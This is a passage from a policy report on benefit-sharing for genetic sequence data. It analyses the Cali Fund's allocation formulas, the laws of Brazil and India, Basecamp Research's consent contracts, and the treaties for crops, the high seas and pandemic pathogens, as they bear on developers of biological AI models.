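The interim formula does not take geographical origin into account. If a company made large profits from an enzyme closely related to the one from the Malaysian mangrove, Malaysia would receive the same amount as if nobody had sampled the mangrove, because the system does not trace anything. The fund's payments therefore look much like ordinary conservation aid. The draft's preamble stresses the "distinctive nature" of the Cali Fund as a benefit-sharing fund, but the formula gives 70% of the weight to the index that governments already use to distribute aid. Governments may be tempted to let the fund's payments replace aid,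 since delegates in Yerevan complained of falling aid and a 27% drop in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030, as Carbon Brief reported.

The community half has a related weakness. The country formula divides it, so communities receive more if their country has a high biodiversity score, regardless of how many people belong to them or how much land they look after. Within each country, the draft allows payment through the government, institutions that the communities choose, or both, in line with national law. The draft also sets the communities' share at a flat 50%, although governments in Cali described it as "at least half".

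### What happens when a formula counts sequences

Makowska-Curran's paper gives good reasons for caution about the obvious fix, which is to restore origin as a criterion. It applies 10,302 combinations of weights and formulas to 191 parties, using one public indicator for each criterion. For biodiversity, it uses the Biodiversity Habitat Index, which estimates the variety of species that a country's remaining habitat can sustain. For need, it uses the inverse of each country's rate of contribution to the UN budget, so the poorest countries score highest. For origin, it counts the organisms with a country label in the INSDC archives, excluding human sequences and duplicates.

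When the formula counts only origin, 47.8% of the money goes to the Western European and Others Group, a UN grouping that includes Canada and Australia, and 6.4% goes to African states. When it counts only need, the Western group receives 2.5% and African states 41.2%. If half of a $150 million fund went to countries, African states would receive about $4.8 million under the origin-only formula and $30.9 million under the need-only formula.

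| What the formula counts | Share to African states | Amount from $75 million |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of sequence data only | 6.4% | $4.8 million |
| Biodiversity only | 27.8% | $20.9 million |
| All three criteria, equal weights | 31.6% | $23.7 million |
| Need only | 41.2% | $30.9 million |

The origin result mostly reflects where scientists have sequenced a lot and labelled their records. Canada alone has about 1.5 million labelled entries, 29% of the total, while the median country has 3,517. Namibia has none, which is implausible because biologists have studied its desert plants and animals for decades. The zero may be a processing error, since data software commonly reads Namibia's country code, NA, as "not available". Whatever the cause, Namibia would lose a significant amount of money under a formula that relied on this count.

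The paper's estimate that 47.8% of the money would go to wealthy countries assumes that those countries are eligible, but decision 16/2 reserves the country money for developing countries and economies in transition. If the Western group were excluded and the remaining shares scaled up, African states would receive about 12% under the origin criterion, and slightly more if Japan and other rich Asian countries were also excluded. That is still less than half of what they would receive if the money were divided by biodiversity alone. Developing countries that already have strong laboratories, such as Brazil and India, would gain the most. The 47.8% figure is therefore best read as evidence that the indicator is bad, rather than as a forecast of payments.

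Makowska-Curran suggests using the logarithm of each country's count of labelled entries, which cuts the Western share under the origin criterion from 47.8% to 16.0%. Canada has about 440 times as many labelled entries as the median country, but the logarithm of its count is only 1.7 times as large. This reduces the distortion from uneven sequencing, but it does so by giving most countries similar scores. The measure still depends on sequencing activity, and the result is closer to an equal share for every country.

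### Same weights, different arithmetic

Even after governments agree on the criteria and their weights, they have to decide how to combine them. The paper compares two methods. *B*, *G* and *N* are a country's scores for biodiversity, geographical origin and need, and the *w* terms are the weights, which add up to 1:

additive score = *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*G* + *w*₃*N*

multiplicative score = *B*^*w*₁ × *G*^*w*₂ × *N*^*w*₃

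Each country's share is its score divided by the sum of all countries' scores. With the additive method, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. With the multiplicative method, a score near zero on any criterion pulls down the country's overall score.

In a hypothetical world of two countries, the richer one has 40% of the biodiversity, 90% of the labelled sequences and 1% of the need, and the poorer one has the rest. With equal weights in both methods, the additive method gives the richer country 44% of the money and the poorer one 56%, while the multiplicative method gives them 28% and 72%. The richer country gets less under the multiplicative method because multiplying by its tiny need score lowers its whole score.

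Makowska-Curran found a shift of similar size with real data. Moving from the additive to the multiplicative method with equal weights cut the Western group's share from 21.3% to 8.0%, a drop of 13.3 points, and raised the African share from 25.1% to 35.3%. This result depends on scoring each country by its share of the world total. Under the paper's usual method, which rescales every indicator so that the lowest country scores 0 and the highest scores 1, the same switch moves only 1.9 points.

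Although the three weights are nominally equal, the averages in the paper imply that origin decides only about 2.6% of the money, need about 32% and biodiversity about 65%. Origin has so little effect because nearly all countries score close to zero on it. On the 0-to-1 scale, Canada scores 1 and the median country about 0.002, whereas most countries fall somewhere in the middle on the biodiversity index. Two delegations could therefore agree on "one third each" and still expect very different divisions.

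The choice of biodiversity indicator also affects how evenly the money is divided. On the paper's index, the top country, Suriname, scores only 1.6 times as high as the bottom one, Bangladesh, so the money is spread fairly evenly. The Global Environment Facility's approach tends to concentrate money in countries with exceptionally many species. Since the interim formula gives the facility's index 70% of the weight, it could divide the money much less evenly than the paper's biodiversity index does. The interim formula is additive, and the provision sets no ceiling for any one country, whereas the facility's own formula has had a 10% ceiling.

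### Who would gain overall

Makowska-Curran estimates that companies would pay $929 million a year if participation resembles that in other voluntary schemes, with the middle 90% of simulated outcomes ranging from $591 million to $1.296 billion. Assuming a slow start, the paper's total for the ten years to 2035 is $4.3 billion in present value. Doubling all three size thresholds would exempt 43.5% of eligible companies but lower the full-compliance total by only 7.4%, because the largest companies supply most of the money. Charging every company on revenue, or every profitable company on profit, would roughly double that total.

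The paper compares what companies in each region would pay with what the region's countries would receive from the half of the money that goes to countries, about $464 million a year. With equal weights, companies in African states would pay $7 million and the states would receive $147 million. Latin America and the Caribbean would receive $90 million more than its companies paid. The Western group would pay $322 million more than it received, and the Asia-Pacific group $367 million more, of which China accounts for $268 million. Company records for Africa are incomplete, so the African gain is probably somewhat overstated.

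For 33 countries, the choice of weights determines whether they gain or lose money. Canada would gain $2.2 million a year with equal weights and $131 million if only origin counted. Brazil would usually pay more than it received, but would gain $6.9 million under the origin criterion. These countries have a direct financial interest in a debate that looks technical, and they have a vote in a body that decides by consensus.

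The flows are small compared with the need. Makowska-Curran cites an annual shortfall in biodiversity funding of roughly $700 billion, and $929 million would cover a little over a thousandth of it. For many provider countries, learning to use sequence data may be worth more than their share of the pool.

### Training, computing, joint research and access to models

The universities, start-ups and non-profits that build many of the biological models owe no money, but they are still expected to share non-monetary benefits. Governments tied these benefits to needs that the recipients identify themselves, including help producing, storing and using sequence data.

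A developer could help the mangrove team by training two of its members to adapt a protein model to enzymes that work in salt water, giving the university time on the developer's computers, or letting the team use a closed model without charge. In a joint project, the Malaysian scientists would help choose the questions and share in the publications and patents. This is worth more than a place on a course because they would keep a claim on the results. In its Yerevan statement, on Forest & Finance, the CBD Alliance goes further and asks for provider countries and communities to have a real voice in how others produce, govern and use the data.

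The expectations for non-monetary benefits are much looser than the rules on money. They include no rate, size test or certificate. An existing information-sharing platform under the Convention would publicise requests for help and display what users are already doing, but nobody is responsible for judging whether a contribution is enough. A developer could therefore present a workshop it already planned to hold as its contribution.

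Companies might also prefer to give software instead of money, since another copy of a model costs them almost nothing. The decision describes non-monetary benefits as "complementary" to payment, and only monetary contributions count toward a Cali Fund certificate. A large company that donated computing time would therefore still be expected to pay.

### Whether open weights already share the benefit

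Developers who publish their model weights can argue that they already share benefits, because anyone in any country can download the model. Governments accepted similar reasoning for data, and the secretariat's guide counts public databases as a form of non-monetary benefit-sharing.

The answer has a lot of truth in it for smaller models. The largest version of ESMC has 6 billion weights, which take up about 12 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one good graphics card. With that card, the mangrove team could score all 5,700 possible single changes to an enzyme of 300 amino acids and pick a few dozen to test. The team may not need the card, because Biohub has already run the model on 6.8 billion proteins and published the results. Scientists in poorer countries also use free resources when they have them, as Scholz and colleagues found for sequences from developing countries.

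That study concerned data, however, and using a few sequences in a paper takes far less equipment than adapting a large model. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion weights, about 80 gigabytes, which is more than most single graphics cards can hold. Fully retraining a model on local data takes several times as much memory as running it. Laboratory work adds to the expense. If DNA costs 10 cents a letter, the DNA for a hundred designs of the enzyme would cost $9,000, before any testing.

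Makowska-Curran's figures give some indirect evidence that these means are unevenly spread. A country's number of labelled sequences closely tracks its research infrastructure, and the median country has a tiny fraction as many as Canada. Companies in African states account for 0.8% of the fund's expected income, partly because the records are incomplete but mainly because the region has few large companies in the listed sectors. A Kenyan laboratory may be able to run ESMC but have no local firm that could turn a good design into a product.

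The objection that few laboratories in poorer countries can use open models is therefore overstated for prediction but much more convincing for commercial development. Open weights are also available to everyone on equal terms, including large drug companies, whose staff and laboratories let them gain the most. If those companies don't count as users when they only run someone else's model, publication could reduce what reaches the fund. A developer that restricts release for safety reasons can make only part of the argument that open release shares benefits.

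Open weights are a benefit, but a weak substitute for sharing with the countries that supplied the data. They would be a better substitute if developers also published small models that run on ordinary computers, offered free access to hosted versions of the large ones, and paid for some of the laboratory tests. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's proposed method for reviewing the mechanism, the gap in capacity to use sequence data is already one of the outcomes the fund is supposed to improve. Reviewers could measure the contribution of open models by searching papers for the models' names and recording where the authors work. This should be easier than it was for sequences, because scientists who use a model usually name it.

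## National laws and contracts with countries of origin

Large companies can choose whether to contribute to the Cali Fund, but a national law can require payment and punish those who refuse. It can also apply to a developer that is too small to be expected to contribute to the fund, or that already holds the fund's certificate. Governments deliberately left room for such laws in Cali in 2024.

### What decision 16/2 leaves to each country

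In paragraph 26 of the annex to decision 16/2, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited countries with their own benefit-sharing rules on sequence data to "align them with the multilateral mechanism", so that users are not expected to share benefits twice. The paragraph leaves national measures intact, so a country can ignore the invitation without breaking a commitment. The parties did not specify what alignment would involve. Brazil, for example, could waive its binding charge for certificate holders or deduct what a company had paid into the fund.

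Brazil has little reason to do either. If a drug company sold $1 billion a year of a medicine developed from a Brazilian microbe, Brazil's standard charge of 1% of the product's net revenue would bring in $10 million a year. If Brazil gave that up, it would depend on its share of the Cali Fund. Under the interim formula in the Yerevan draft, a large forest country with 2% of the biodiversity index would receive about $2.3 million from a $150 million distribution, including the money for its communities.

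India strengthened the protection for national law in the final session of COP16. Ramakrishnan (2024), in *COP16 adopts initial modalities for DSI multilateral mechanism with last-minute amendments*, reports that India objected to the draft and that, after long negotiations, the words "without prejudice to national legislation" were added to paragraph 1, which defines the data that the mechanism covers. Ramakrishnan concludes that countries remain free to run their own systems for sequence data. He works for Third World Network, which campaigns for that outcome, but the wording supports his conclusion.

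Paragraph 1 also lets countries narrow the mechanism's scope, because the mechanism covers only data that became public in compliance with national law. If a country requires a permit to publish sequences from its organisms, the mechanism does not cover sequences published without one. A company that trained a model on those sequences could pay the Cali Fund in full and still face an unexpected claim from that country.

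### Brazil charges for the finished product

Brazil regulates benefit sharing through Law 13,123 of 2015 and its implementing Decree 8,772 of 2016. Brazil's Ministry of the Environment's *Genetic Heritage, Associated Traditional Knowledge and Benefit Sharing* (2022) contains English translations of both. The law defines genetic heritage as "genetic information" from plants, animals, microbes and other species, including substances that their metabolism produces. This definition avoids the international dispute over whether sequence data can be genetic material. The law covers microbes isolated on Brazilian territory but excludes human genetic heritage.

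Suppose that the oil-eating bacterium from the earlier examples had lived in a Brazilian mangrove. The biologist who sequences it must register the research in SisGen, a government online system, before publishing the result or applying for a patent. If a cosmetics brand later sells a cleanser containing the enzyme, it must notify the government before issuing the first invoice, and normally has a year to present a benefit-sharing agreement. The brand owes 1% of the cleanser's annual net revenue, though the government can lower the rate for a whole industry to as little as 0.1%. If the brand instead funds a conservation project or training in Brazil, it has to spend only 75% of what it would owe.

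In Brazil, only the manufacturer of the finished product pays, no matter who did the research. Ingredient makers, process developers, companies that license out patents, and small businesses owe nothing. For agricultural products, the last producer of seed or other reproductive material in the chain pays. The charge therefore never builds up along the chain as the Cali Fund's can. In the earlier example, the fund would collect at most 12.5 cents on $100 of cleanser, in three payments, while Brazil would collect up to a dollar in one.

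The genetic component must also be one of the key elements that add value to the product, through either its function or its marketing appeal. An enzyme that dissolves oil in a cleanser would probably qualify, but one used to dye cloth might not, because none of it remains in the shirt. World Rainforest Movement's *The Brazilian Biodiversity Law* lists the restriction to finished products and the exemption of small firms among the ways the law lets companies avoid sharing benefits. The criticism is fair for the dye, but charging one visible seller is much easier to enforce than charging everyone who contributed to the product.

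### Whether training is access under Brazilian law

A model developer who never sells a finished product does not seem to owe Brazil's benefit-sharing charge, because a model is at most an intermediate product or a process. Registration is a separate duty that depends on "access", which the law defines as research or technological development on samples of genetic heritage.

The decree supports arguments both for and against treating training as access. It excludes reading or querying genetic information in databases from the definition of access, even during research and development. It also excludes "comparison and extraction", but only outside research and development, which implies that comparing and extracting sequences to develop something can be access. A developer would rely on the exclusion for reading, since a training program reads sequences. A regulator could answer that the developer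 first copied whole collections and then built a product from patterns the sequences share. The developer has the slightly better case, because the regulator's argument rests on an implication.

If training does count as access, the duty to register falls on Brazilians and Brazilian organisations, wherever they work, and on foreign organisations that work with a Brazilian research institution. A start-up in São Paulo that trained on a public copy of the data would have to register, but a Californian company that did so alone would not. The form requires the coordinates of where each organism lived, even if the sequence came from a database. The decree allows the database's own record of origin instead only for material obtained before the law took effect, and it provides for simpler rules on large numbers of records only if the purpose is pure research. Most archive entries do not even name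 a country, so the start-up could not complete the form.

The company that sells the product faces more legal risk than the company that trained the model. Brazil could argue that the cleanser arises from the biologist's original sequencing, which was certainly access, and that it does not legally matter who did the sequencing. This argument is strong if the cleanser contains the natural enzyme or a very similar one. If a biological design model proposed a new enzyme, Brazil would have to show that the design arose from a Brazilian sample, and the model's weights contain no record of that connection.

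### India charges by turnover

India's parliament amended the Biological Diversity Act of 2002 in 2023, the government issued new rules in 2024, and benefit-sharing regulations followed on 29 April 2025. According to the law publisher Conventus Law, neither the 2023 amendment nor the old guidelines explicitly mentioned sequence data, but the 2025 regulations include it in the term "biological resource", so users of sequence data owe a benefit-sharing payment. Shalini Bhutani, an expert on intellectual property, calls this the "biggest visible addition" to the framework (Mongabay India, 2025).

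The ABS Clearing-House (2025), the Convention's register of national measures, includes an official summary of India's regulations. The summary classes them as legally binding and lists compliance with the Cali decisions on sequence data among their purposes. India therefore uses a non-binding decision on a shared fund to justify its own binding charge.

Anyone who intends to use Indian biological resources commercially, sequence data included, has to approach the National Biodiversity Authority beforehand, as the compliance firm Lexplosion explains. The Authority's approval is also necessary before anyone obtains a patent or similar right. Users with an annual turnover above 10 million rupees must file a yearly statement of the resources they used. The payment is a percentage of the product's ex-factory sale price before taxes, and the percentage rises with the company's turnover. Drishti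 IAS, a firm that prepares candidates for India's civil service examinations, sets out the scale:

| Annual turnover | Share of the product's ex-factory price |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 million rupees | None |
| 50 to 500 million rupees | 0.2% |
| 500 million to 2.5 billion rupees | 0.4% |
| Above 2.5 billion rupees | 0.6% |

A large company that sells 1 billion rupees' worth of cleanser at the factory gate would owe 6 million rupees, or 0.6%. For especially valuable resources such as sandalwood, the regulations set a minimum of 5% of the sale price. Under the 2014 rules, a company could choose to base its payment on what it had spent on the raw material, according to Mongabay India. A company using sequence data would have owed nothing under that option, since downloading the data is free.

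India's payment scale is based on ex-factory prices, so it suits manufacturers better than AI companies. A developer that sells subscriptions to a protein model has no ex-factory price, and a general-purpose chatbot has no specific product to which the sequences contributed. India could treat the subscription as the product, or wait until a customer makes something with the model's help. Law firms that explain the rules concentrate on manufacturers. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, for example, cover the payment scale, the possible waiver of upfront payments for academic research, and the different obligations of Indian and foreign companies.

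Whether India could charge a foreign developer for training on a public copy of Indian sequence data depends on how its 2024 rules are read. They cover resources, including sequence data, "occurring in or obtained from India". That phrase covers an Indian soil bacterium's genome on an American server if it refers to where the organism came from, but not if it refers to where the developer got the file. The first reading fits the purpose of the law better, because developers could easily avoid a rule that applied only to downloads from Indian computers. But it would require them to seek approval for nearly every large training set, since India is among the larger suppliers of labelled sequences.

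A developer could also challenge the regulations themselves in an Indian court, arguing that officials had no power to add sequence data because Parliament did not put it into the Act. The government would reply that the Act expressly instructs it to make regulations on access and benefit-sharing. The outcome probably depends on whether judges think a "biological resource" can be information, the same question that divided governments in 2018.

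### Several countries, one product

The two national systems differ from each other as much as they differ from the Cali Fund.

| | Cali Fund | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding | Binding |
| Who pays | Large companies in listed sectors that use sequence data | Maker of the finished product, or the last seed producer | Commercial users with turnover above 50 million rupees |
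| Charge | 1% of the company's profit or 0.1% of its revenue | 1% of the product's net revenue, or as little as 0.1% by sectoral agreement | 0.2% to 0.6% of the product's ex-factory price |
| Foreign developer that trains on a public copy | Expected to pay if large | Probably owes nothing, though a product maker may owe money | Arguably needs approval |

Neither system takes account of the other. Brazil charges only once for a product that draws on several Brazilian species, but it gives no credit for what the maker has paid India. If ten countries each charged 1% on an enzyme from a model trained on sequences from all ten, the maker would owe 10% of its revenue from the product, which is the entire profit margin of many businesses. This is the best argument for a multilateral mechanism and the reason companies care so much about paragraph 26. In practice, however, the maker is much more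 likely to pay none of the ten, because no country could prove that its sequences had contributed to the enzyme.

### What a state can enforce against a foreign developer

Brazilian authorities can act when a company wants to sell a product in Brazil, although they cannot inspect foreign data centres. If a French brand makes the cleanser in France, its importer, subsidiary or sales representative in Brazil is jointly liable for the payment. If these companies do not supply the sales figures in time, the government can set the amount from the best information available. It can also fine a company up to 10 million reais for each offence, seize the products and stop their sale until the company complies. A large company could easily afford the fine, but losing the Brazilian market for a successful product would do it more harm.

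Governments can also exert control through patents. In Brazil, an applicant must state whether the invention involved access to genetic heritage. If the required registration is missing, the applicant has thirty days to produce it or lose the application. In India, the Biodiversity Authority must approve the patent before it is granted, and the 2024 rules let an official investigate breaches and set a penalty. These controls are effective against a drug company that needs patents in both countries, but have little effect on a developer that releases open weights, because it needs no patent and sells nothing.

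A provider country needs help from the user's government to enforce its law outside its own market. The Nagoya Protocol does not bind the United States, and its duty of cooperation may not extend to sequence data. Brazil's law anticipates separate agreements under which a foreign manufacturer's affiliates in a partner country would also be liable. Without such agreements, the main risk a claim poses to a developer with no business in Brazil is damage to its reputation.

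Authorities also have difficulty obtaining evidence. John and Chandrashekar (2026), in *CBD COP17*, cite an analysis in which Third World Network warns that the major databases let people download sequences anonymously and build commercial products from them. An authority therefore cannot find out from the archive who downloaded its country's data. Tu's test can show that a model learned protein sequences, but not whose they were. Developers that publish their training data, as the Arc Institute does, are the easiest to accuse, so a strict national law gives developers a reason to keep that data secret, when provider countries need them to disclose it.

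### Agreements that follow the sample

A contract avoids much of the difficulty of enforcing national law abroad, because the foreign recipient accepts the terms before it receives anything. Brazil requires a contract for every sample its scientists ship abroad for research. The recipient agrees to comply with Brazilian law, and disputes go to a Brazilian court or to arbitration. If the contract allows the recipient to pass the sample on, every later recipient must sign the same terms.

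Brazil also tried to keep control of the genetic information. A scientist who sends a sample abroad only for sequencing does not need a signed contract, but must formally tell the laboratory to return or destroy the sample. The laboratory may not pass on the information, develop a product from it or patent it. These restrictions stop mattering once the Brazilian scientist publishes the sequence, because later users have agreed to nothing except perhaps the database's terms of use.

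### Basecamp Research

Basecamp Research avoids that break by not publishing most of what it collects. Glen Gowers and Oli Vince founded the London company in 2019, and according to Ingham its teams have since made about 150 expeditions to places such as ice caps, volcanoes and the sea floor. They sequence the DNA in soil and water and add the results to a private database called BaseData. According to Basecamp Research's *Collaborate with us under the Nagoya Protocol*, the company obtains prior informed consent, a contract and permits for each sample. In return it offers local partners money up front, equipment, training and royalties if a product succeeds.

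The company has described its agreement with Cameroon in the most detail. In an August 2024 announcement, Basecamp Research (2024) says the partnership followed nearly two years of work with the government, non-profit groups and communities. Four communities agreed to allow sampling. Cameroonian scientists would receive training, a molecular laboratory, research money and shared data, and a local conservation group, AJESH, would work with the company. An official who led the development of Cameroon's access rules praised the inclusion of indigenous and local people in the negotiations. The company made the announcement at UN talks on sequence data, where it was representing industry and promoting its business model to governments.

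The announcement describes the royalties in two ways. Its summary promises them when the data are used in commercial research "or to train Artificial Intelligence models", so training alone would trigger payment. The main text promises them whenever the company's models use Cameroonian data to design proteins, so somebody has to decide which designs used those data. For a model trained on all its data together, that could be every design or none.

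In 2024, the company paid what it called its first wave of royalties to 37 communities and organisations in 13 countries. The money came from revenue that clients earned using the database for projects such as enzymes that break down plastic and cleaner ways to dye clothes. AllMind's *Could data from 100 million species help cure disease?*, a news summary from March 2026, reports a total of 60 recipient organisations in 21 countries since 2023. The two accounts differ on the year of the first payment, but both indicate that the number of recipients has grown.

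### How much data, and which models

*Breaking Through Biology's Data Wall*, a paper by Basecamp Research, reports that in late 2024 BaseData held 9.8 billion new genes from more than a million newly discovered species and was growing by over 2 billion genes a month. The samples came from 26 countries and autonomous regions. According to a June 2025 company announcement, *Yielding Enormous New Database Purpose-Built for Generative Foundation Models in Biology*, more than 125 communities took part. Basecamp Research says the network covered 31 countries by March 2026.

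In January 2026 the company introduced the EDEN models, which it uses to design medicines. R&D World reports that the company trained them entirely on BaseData, which held more than 10 trillion tokens, the units of text that a model processes. That is about the size of Evo 2's public training set if each token is one DNA letter. The company is now building what it calls the Trillion Gene Atlas with Anthropic, Nvidia and two makers of sequencing machines, and aims to cover more than 100 million species. Its September 2026 funding will pay for collecting in Oceania and the high Arctic and for new EDEN models.

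EDEN is good evidence that a developer can train a large biological model without copying public archives, but weaker evidence that a developer can avoid using them altogether. Basecamp still uses public sequence data, because it can call a gene new only after comparing it with genes others have published. Under the Cali Fund's rules, that comparison could be enough to make the company a contributor if it grows enough to meet the size test.

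### What consent costs and what it makes traceable

Public sequences cost a developer almost nothing. Expeditions are also cheap per gene, because a single soil sample contains the DNA of many species. If Basecamp had spent all of the $85 million it had raised by March 2026 on collecting the 9.8 billion genes, each would have cost less than one cent. Time is a more serious obstacle. Agreements with four communities in Cameroon took two years of preparation, and a university group or small start-up could not repeat that in 26 countries before training its first model.

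Basecamp argues that public data are worse as well as legally risky. Its 2025 announcement says that 70% of all sequence data come from ten species, and that commercial users of public databases face growing legal scrutiny. The paper says that five species account for 68% of the Sequence Read Archive. Both figures exaggerate the problem for training, because developers already remove many near-duplicate sequences. Basecamp also profits if customers worry about public data. But it says it can show a provider country the agreement behind any of its sequences, and few of its competitors could do the same.

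Because Basecamp has a complete record of where its sequences came from, it could measure Cameroon's contribution by training small models with and without the Cameroonian sequences. Missing origin labels make this comparison unreliable for public data. According to AllMind, Basecamp has built systems that track where samples came from and attribute later value to them. The tracking claim is credible, but how much value is attributed to each sample depends on the rule Basecamp chooses.

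Suppose a client pays $10 million for an enzyme designed with EDEN, and the contracts set aside 2%, or $200,000, for royalties. If Cameroon supplied 3% of the genes in the database and the company divides the money by share of the data, Cameroon receives $6,000. If the company instead pays only the country that supplied the enzyme's closest natural relative, Cameroon receives either all $200,000 or nothing. Both rules are defensible, but a community that signs a contract without knowing which one applies cannot tell what share of the royalties it has agreed to.

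### What remains private, and the objections

Basecamp's public statements give neither a royalty rate nor the total it has paid, and the announcement on Cameroon does not explain how the company divides money among providers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Cameroon does better or worse than it would under a law like Brazil's, which has a public rate of 1%. The company's valuation is also undisclosed, although it told reporters in September 2026 that the figure was "very close" to $1 billion. Basecamp has paid sixty organisations, a respectable number for a young company, but that count does not show whether they received hundreds of dollars or thousands.

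Private contracts also put communities in a weak position, because Basecamp knows what its database is worth and how its models perform, while a village does not. Brazil's law partly addresses this by setting a public rate, so communities do not have to negotiate one, at least when only genetic heritage is used. Basecamp's 2024 announcement refers to the landowner's consent for each data point, which is narrower than the consent of everyone who lives from the land. Microbes also cross property lines and borders, so a neighbouring community with the same bacteria could receive nothing.

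Scientists could also object that a private database excludes everyone who has not made a deal with the company. Cameroon's scientists get shared data under their agreement, but a laboratory in Ghana that studies related species gets nothing. If many countries chose exclusive contracts over publication, public archives would grow more slowly for the regions they cover worst.

Even under a generous and public contract, a community cannot easily withdraw its consent for training. It can refuse further sampling, and the company can delete the community's sequences from its database, but the patterns EDEN learned from them stay in the weights until the company trains a new model without those sequences.

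## Separate treaties for crops, the high seas and pathogens

The laws of Brazil and India, and Basecamp's contract with Cameroon, all base obligations on the territory where an organism lived. That works badly for crops, whose ancestors come from dozens of countries; for life in the high seas, which belongs to no country; and for pathogens, which cross borders and which vaccine makers need within days. Governments have negotiated separate agreements for all three.

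Public archives store sequences covered by different treaties together. Sett, Kress and colleagues (2024), in *Harmonize rules for digital sequence information benefit-sharing across UN frameworks*, sorted the INSDC's entries by the agreement that would apply to each. About 56% came from organisms within the scope of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 10% from crops, 3% from pathogens that might cause a pandemic and less than 1% from the high seas. Another 19% were reference sequences from patent applications, and about 11%, including human data and synthetic sequences, fell outside all four agreements. The count assumes that every country has ratified all four agreements and ignores the dates on which they took effect, so it overstates how much of the archive anyone could charge for today. But a developer that copies the whole archive copies data from all four groups, and the records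 do not show which agreement applies to each entry.

### Crops: a contract that comes with the seed

A modern wheat variety may have ancestors from twenty countries, and a breeder could not realistically negotiate with all of them. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, in force since 2004 under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, replaces those negotiations with a common pool. Member governments put into it their public seed collections of 64 crops and forage plants, including wheat, rice, maize and potatoes but not soybeans or tomatoes. Anyone who wants seed from the pool signs the same standard contract and may use the seed for "research, breeding and training for food and agriculture", but not to develop drugs or other industrial products. "Training" means teaching people, and neither the treaty nor the contract mentions AI.

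Under the 2006 contract, payment depends on whether the recipient lets others breed from the varieties it develops. A company that sells a variety containing material from the pool, and uses a patent to stop others from breeding with it, owes 1.1% of sales less a 30% deduction, or 0.77%. That is $385,000 a year on annual sales of $50 million. If others can breed from the variety freely, payment is voluntary. A company can instead choose to pay 0.5% of its sales of all varieties of the crop for ten years. The money goes to a shared fund that supports farmers in developing countries, not to the country that supplied the seed. The company is bound because it signed the contract, and disputes can go to international arbitration.

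Downloading a wheat genome doesn't require signing a contract, so a developer can train a protein model on every public wheat sequence and owe nothing under the 2006 terms. If a breeder then uses the model to choose a useful mutation and introduces it into wheat from the pool, any money the breeder owes is for using the seed. Governments have been negotiating changes to the system since 2013, with sequence data among the hardest points, and took a package of reforms to the treaty's Governing Body in Lima in November 2025. Any charge for sequences in such a contract would reach only people who sign it. Breeders sign because they need seed, but AI developers have no such need.

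### The high seas: governments pay and users report

No government can give consent for the use of genetic material from the high seas, such as a microbe from a hydrothermal vent in the middle of the Atlantic. The agreement on marine biological diversity of areas beyond national jurisdiction, adopted in 2023, covers this material. Of the three regimes, it is the only one that states in its own text that benefit-sharing extends to "digital sequence information", though it does not define the term. It took effect on 17 January 2026 for the states that have joined. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

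Suppose a French research ship plans to sample the vent. Its organisers must notify the clearing-house, a public information platform, six months before the voyage or as early as possible, and the clearing-house issues an identifier for that batch of samples. Within a year of collection, the organisers must report where they have deposited the samples and sequences. If a company in a member state later uses the material, that state must ensure that the company reports where to find the resulting papers, patents and products, along with any available sales figures. For sequence data, the duty to report later use applies only "where practicable".

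Governments make the first payments. Each developed member state pays its assessed contribution to the agreement's budget, plus half that amount into a special fund. If the budget were $10 million and France's share were 5%, France would pay $500,000 towards the budget and $250,000 into the fund, whether or not any French company had used a marine gene. The agreement's Conference of the Parties can later add charges tied to use, such as payments at stages of product development, a percentage of sales, or a fee based on a country's overall activity. The Conference's first meeting is due by January 2027.

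The agreement does not mention AI. Its definition of utilization is close to the Nagoya Protocol's and fits the training of a biological model about as well, so a developer in a member state might have to report training on vent microbes. The agreement also covers later use of sequences generated before 2026, unless a member state opted out. But a developer that has merged several collections and kept only the sequence letters no longer has the batch identifiers, and could reasonably answer that reporting was not practicable. The identifiers are useful to a laboratory that studies one microbe, but developers would have to change how they prepare training data to make them useful for a model.

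### Pathogens: samples and sequences for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO), because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which manufacturers that receive samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses sign contracts to provide vaccines, other products or licences. The framework never settled what users of the viruses' sequences owe.

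The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, extends the exchange to other pathogens and to sequences through a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Governments left the details to an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they finish the annex. They missed the May 2026 deadline, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. According to Third World Network, the extension allowed for a special session to adopt the annex in 2026, but Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), a report for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, found that negotiators thought this unlikely. The ninth round of talks, from 2 to 13 November, ended without a finished text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. The agreement then needs sixty ratifications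 to take effect, so as of December 2026 PABS imposes no obligations.

The IGWG Bureau's *Draft PABS Annex text* (2026), which the officers running the negotiations issued in March, sets out the full proposed exchange, although governments have since revised parts of it. If a laboratory in Vietnam found a dangerous new coronavirus, Vietnam would assess the risk, send a sample to a laboratory in a WHO-coordinated network and upload the sequence to a WHO-recognised database. Each sample and sequence would carry a permanent identifier. The database would have to keep the identifier and the country of origin, give access free of charge and notify users that using the sequence commits them to an agreement with the WHO.

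A company that makes vaccines, drugs or tests would sign a contract with the WHO. In a pandemic, it would aim to make 20% of its production available to the organisation as it was produced, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. Manufacturers would also pay an annual sum and choose at least two further commitments from a list that includes training, joint research and licences for producers in developing countries. The March text contains no figure for the annual payment. By July, delegates were discussing a subscription, an access fee and a percentage of revenue, and disagreed on whether the percentage should be compulsory, according to the negotiators' summary, *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026).

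Negotiators have not fixed the list of pathogens either. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports broad agreement in the September round on combining a list with criteria for unknown pathogens. Negotiators also deleted a note about possibly excluding influenza, which leaves open how PABS would fit with the 2011 influenza framework. They have not agreed to make sharing a legal duty. Some developing countries will not accept one unless users sign contracts and share benefits early in an outbreak, before it becomes a pandemic.

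### What a model developer would owe under PABS

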